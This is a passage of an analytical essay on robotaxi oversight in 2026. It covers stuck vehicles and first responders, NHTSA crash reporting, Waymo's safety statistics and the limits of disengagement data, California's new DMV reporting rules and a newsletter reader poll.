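These episodes don't show whether openness would raise trust over several years. The reactions came from senators, journalists and people who post videos, and nobody in these episodes measured public trust before and after a disclosure. In her next item on 20 February, Korosec reported that New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, had withdrawn a proposal to legalize robotaxis outside New York City. Mistrust could have been a reason, but Hochul's spokesman told Korosec only that "the support was not there".

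### Stuck cars and first responders

Remote staff cannot free every car. Waymo has its own roadside assistance team, but Sean O'Kane found at least six cases in which emergency workers had to move its cars, including one during the response to the Austin mass shooting. O'Kane concluded that Waymo relies on taxpayer-funded services to move its vehicles. Korosec noted that Waymo did not give news outlets a statement at the time of the Austin incident. In its letter to Markey less than two weeks before the shooting, Waymo had written only that its event response team works with law enforcement and arranges towing.

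In her 27 March issue, Korosec wrote that opinions on robotaxi companies' reliance on emergency workers ranged from "unacceptable" to "no big deal". She quoted Alan Wong, a San Francisco supervisor, who said that "our first responders should not be AAA", the motoring club that rescues stranded drivers. Looking ahead, she warned that Motional, Zoox and Tesla might each depend on emergency workers to a different degree.

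One reporter could find six incidents, so six is a minimum and can't be used to calculate a rate, though it is very few for a service that was giving 500,000 rides a week. A car that blocks an ambulance also does more harm than one that blocks a side street at night. Korosec's warning assumes that stuck cars will become more common as fleets grow. Better software could offset some of that increase, and regular counts from the companies would show whether it does.

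Tesla told Markey that remote driving lets its staff move a badly placed car without waiting for a first responder. But its robotaxis have crashed at least twice while a remote operator was driving. California's new rules require companies to have a two-way link to the vehicle and respond within 30 seconds.

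## Crash figures and California's reporting rules, to 2026

Robotaxi companies could decline to tell a senator how often their cars need help, but they must report serious crashes to the government. Since 2021, a standing order from NHTSA has required the manufacturers and operators it names to report certain crashes that involve driver assistance or an automated driving system. The agency publishes most of what they send.

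### What the federal order collects

NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* requires companies to report a crash only if a driver-assistance or automated driving system was in use within 30 seconds of it. This window stops a company from leaving out a crash because the driver grabbed the wheel a moment before impact. With driver assistance, the crash must also have killed someone, sent someone to hospital, set off an air bag or struck a vulnerable road user such as a pedestrian. For automated driving systems, companies must also report crashes in which a vehicle is towed, and many that only damage property.

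NHTSA has amended the order several times, and the latest version took effect in June 2025. Companies now have five days, instead of one, to report the most serious crashes. NHTSA's *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026) explains that the old deadline forced companies to keep staff available at weekends, while the agency's own follow-up often began several days later. NHTSA also stopped requiring reports of every minor crash. A robotaxi company no longer has to report a crash if another vehicle bumps its robotaxi, nobody is hurt and the damage is expected to cost less than $1,000. A fall in the crash count after June 2025 could therefore come partly from the new threshold.

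The order's largest omission is mileage. Companies do not have to report how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles drive, so crash rates cannot be calculated from these data alone. If one company has 40 crashes in 20 million miles and another has 10 in 1 million, the second has five times as many crashes per mile, but the first appears to have the worse record in NHTSA's files because it reported more crashes.

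The figures for driver assistance also depend on how manufacturers learn of crashes. Some cars transmit crash data to the manufacturer almost immediately, while other manufacturers learn of a crash only if the owner contacts them. NHTSA warns that a company with better data may report more crashes for that reason alone.

Companies can also ask the agency to keep three fields confidential: the version of the system, whether the car was within the conditions it was designed for, and the narrative of what happened. Without the narrative, an outsider may know that a robotaxi hit a fixed object but not why.

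The order was due to expire in April 2026, and NHTSA planned to replace it with a permanent rule, according to Mondaq's *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements for Automated Driving*. In its 2026 filing, the agency asked to keep collecting the reports for three more years. NHTSA has not yet decided how to measure the safety of automated driving, and the Office of Management and Budget lists a planned rulemaking in which the agency would ask the public how to do so.

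### Two Tesla crashes and a Waymo recall

Korosec does not discuss the order itself in her newsletters from 13 March to 15 May 2026, so her view of the 2025 changes and the redactions is unknown. She does report what the filings contain.

On 15 May Korosec covered crashes of Tesla robotaxis that were being driven remotely. There had been at least two since July 2025, according to reports to NHTSA that had until then been partly redacted. The issue's subtitle called this "the surprising detail", the only hint of a judgement.

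A person was driving remotely in both crashes, so neither shows that the software steered badly, although the software may have left the car somewhere it needed help. They are better evidence about remote driving, but they can't be used to calculate a crash rate because Tesla has not published how often its staff drive the cars. In July, Walford (2026) reported in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News* that Tesla had submitted four more crash reports, one of them classified as a remote-operator collision.

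In the same issue, Korosec added an "important note" that Waymo's flooding recall had not fully solved the problem. Readers could easily have assumed it had, since a recall normally comes with a remedy. She made no claim in the note about how dangerous the cars are.

Crash reports could miss a fault like this one, because a car that drives into deep water and stalls, or illegally passes a school bus, may not hit anything. The recall also gave the approximate size of Waymo's fleet, which the crash-reporting order does not require companies to report.

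### Waymo's safety figures and the problem of deaths

Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily, and has reported about 90% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers over 127 million miles. David Zipper, who writes about transport policy, objected in January 2026 to treating such figures as proof that robotaxis are safer than people. The mileage total goes out of date quickly, because at the 4 million miles a week that Waymo reported in February, its fleet would cover another 127 million in about 32 weeks.

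If the crashes are common enough to count, a 90% reduction is unlikely to be due to chance. It is harder to judge whether the comparison is fair, which depends on the human crashes and roads Waymo chose to compare itself with. Deaths, however, are rare enough that chance could explain a difference even if the comparison were perfect.

The following calculation illustrates the point and is not an argument that Korosec makes. On 3 April she reported NHTSA's estimate that 36,640 people died on American roads in 2025, or 1.10 for every 100 million vehicle miles. At that rate, 127 million miles would produce

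1.27 × 1.10 ≈ 1.4 deaths.

A fleet exactly as dangerous as the average American vehicle would be expected to have 1.4 deaths in 127 million miles. If deaths occur independently, it would have none about 25% of the time (e^(−1.4)) and three or more about one time in six. Either result would therefore be weak evidence of how dangerous the fleet is.

The fleet would need to drive about 270 million miles without a death before a fleet with the average death rate would have only a 5% chance of doing as well. If robotaxis caused 20% fewer deaths than average, it would take roughly 6 billion miles to distinguish that improvement from luck with similar confidence. Over that distance, they would cause about 54 deaths instead of 68. Waymo would need almost 30 years to drive that far at 4 million miles a week.

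Even the 1.10 is a poor benchmark for robotaxis. It includes high-speed rural highways, while robotaxis work mainly in cities, where there are more pedestrians. If the right figure for their streets were 0.8, expected deaths in 127 million miles would drop to about 1.0, and the chance of none would rise to 36%. The national rate also counts each death once, however many vehicles were in the crash. A company that counted every fatal crash its cars were involved in, including those another driver caused, would need a higher benchmark.

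### Why disengagement reports could not rank companies

Deaths are so rare that a regulator judging a new fleet needs to count something more frequent. For years California counted disengagements, the times during testing when the automated system gives up control or a human takes it. Companies reported them every year, and dividing test miles by disengagements gave a score that looked like a measure of how well the system drove.

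Korosec explained on 1 May 2026 that companies used varying standards for what to report, which made it "impossible to compare the results" or rate the technology.

Suppose two companies each drive 100,000 miles, and the safety operators in each fleet take over 50 times. Five of those takeovers prevent something dangerous. In the other 45, the operator is being cautious or ends the test for a routine reason. If one company reports all 50 and the other reports only the five, their scores are 2,000 and 20,000 miles per disengagement, so the second appears ten times better even though the cars drove identically.

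The score was also flawed because a company could improve it by testing on empty suburban roads, or by telling operators to wait longer before stepping in, which would make the testing more dangerous.

Korosec wrote that reports under the old rule covered takeovers caused by technology failures or safety concerns, but according to the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, companies had to report any deactivation of the automated mode, including precautionary and routine ones. In the example, the count would be 50 under the DMV's description and could be much lower under Korosec's. The DMV concluded that the reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights" and abolished them.

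### What California asks for instead

The California DMV announced the replacement on 28 April 2026 in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). It came in two sets of rules totaling about 100 pages, and Korosec spent most of her next issue on them. Her summary is accurate, but the testing rules in the DMV's *Order to Adopt* add details that affect what the new data can show.

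Companies testing in the state must now send the DMV monthly reports on:

- System failures. A company reports each time a test driver takes over because a malfunction keeps the system from driving reliably. It must give the time, the place and the cause in plain language, even if a simulation suggests that nothing bad would have happened.
- Immobilizations. When a car without a test driver gets stuck, the company reports how long it was stopped, who or what moved it, and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle.
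- Hard braking. This covers slowing by at least 3 metres per second, at more than 5 metres per second squared for half a second or longer, on roads with a speed limit of 35 miles per hour or more.
- Miles driven in automated mode by each vehicle.

These duties begin 120 days after the rules take effect.

In the invented example, both companies should now report the same five takeovers if malfunctions caused all five. People in the industry told Korosec that the new measure was imperfect but clearer than the old one. Companies still have some discretion over what counts as a malfunction. For example, a company could argue that software that misread a cyclist's intentions made a mistake but did not malfunction. Hard braking is less open to dispute because its threshold is a physical measurement, but it is an ambiguous sign of quality because a car that brakes hard for a child has done the right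 thing.

The immobilization reports could show how often emergency workers have to move stuck robotaxis, which Sean O'Kane's six cases did not, because "driven by first responder" is one of the actions a company can list.

California also requires companies to submit a copy of the full federal report on any crash in the state. That should give the DMV the fields that companies can keep from the public. If NHTSA withdraws its order, companies will still have to report to California under the order's June 2025 terms. The requirement would not have revealed Tesla's remote-driving crashes if they happened in Austin, because it covers only crashes in California.

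The rules' 30-second response limit protects emergency workers. From July 2026, a company applying to test without a driver must certify that its staff will answer an emergency telephone line within 30 seconds, and that an official standing beside the car can reach them as quickly through a voice link. The limit does not apply when the car requests remote assistance. For those requests, the company must describe how it decides how many agents to have available, and its safety case must include response times and the average and maximum delay in the connection. That is more than most of the companies told Markey, but it does not include how often the cars request assistance, which he wanted to know.

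Korosec called the change for heavy trucks "the good news for industry". California had banned automated vehicles of 10,001 pounds or more, but now lets companies test and eventually deploy them. A developer must complete 500,000 test miles with a test driver, ten times the requirement for cars, before its trucks can run without one. Up to 400,000 of those miles can be driven in other states. A vice-president of the truck developer Kodiak told Korosec that the company was already preparing its application. Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks* reported Kodiak's view that the rules brought clarity while keeping oversight.

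### The industry's complaint

Korosec heard the word "burdensome" in every conversation she had with people in the industry, always about the requirements to collect and share data. She reported the complaint without saying whether she agreed.

The DMV had already accepted some of the companies' requests. They had asked it to replace disengagement reports with reports of system failures because they feared having to report large numbers of routine events. The DMV also dropped a plan to make truck developers list every route, and kept the two-year term for testing permits.

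NHTSA estimates that complying with its crash-reporting order will take 19,208 hours a year, down from 31,319 under the previous version. At 2,080 working hours per person, that is about nine full-time employees across all the companies that report. California's rules require several kinds of data that the federal order doesn't, so they may cost more per company, which would burden a small startup more than Waymo. But a developer would want to record much of this information anyway, such as braking and mileage, so the complaint is more convincing about formatting and sharing data than about collecting them.

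### "Why not both?"

Since 1 July 2026, California police have been able to issue a "Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance" when a car in automated mode appears to break a traffic law. The company must send the notice to the DMV within 72 hours of receiving it, or within 24 hours if the officer marks it for priority review because the driving seemed dangerous.

As far as Korosec could tell, no fine comes with the notice. Insiders told her that the data mattered more, and their argument is reasonable. A fine of a few hundred dollars would barely affect a company the size of Alphabet, Waymo's parent, while the DMV can limit the size of a fleet, keep it out of certain places or suspend a permit. But the insiders also have an interest in making this argument, because they work for the companies that would pay the fines.

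Korosec did not develop her question, but California's treatment of human drivers supports her. Someone who runs a red light there normally pays a fine and gets a point on their driving record, and drivers with too many points can lose their licence. The fine follows from the violation itself, whereas a record of notices has no effect until an official decides to use it. One possible argument against adding fines, which none of the insiders she cites made, is that companies might contest more notices, making the record slower to compile and less complete.

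The website Live in the Future wrote that the question "deserves repeating", but conceded that accumulated notices would give the DMV documented grounds for restricting a company.

Korosec also polled her readers on the rules as a whole. On 8 May she reported that about 41% of voters thought the rules hit the mark, 27.6% that they went too far and 31% that they weren't restrictive enough. She did not give the number of votes, and the percentages would fit a poll of several thousand people or one of only 29, split 12, 8 and 9. With 29 votes, two people changing their minds could reverse the order of the two smaller groups.

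The voters also chose themselves, a problem that more votes would not fix. Readers of a transportation newsletter are unusually interested in the subject, some of them work for the companies, and those with strong opinions are more likely to vote. The poll also combined trucks, data and traffic violations in one question, so a reader who wanted tickets for robotaxis but no driverless trucks had no suitable answer. The result shows that the readers who voted were divided, but not what Californians think of the rules. It also doesn't show what Korosec thinks of them, since she did not say how she would vote.
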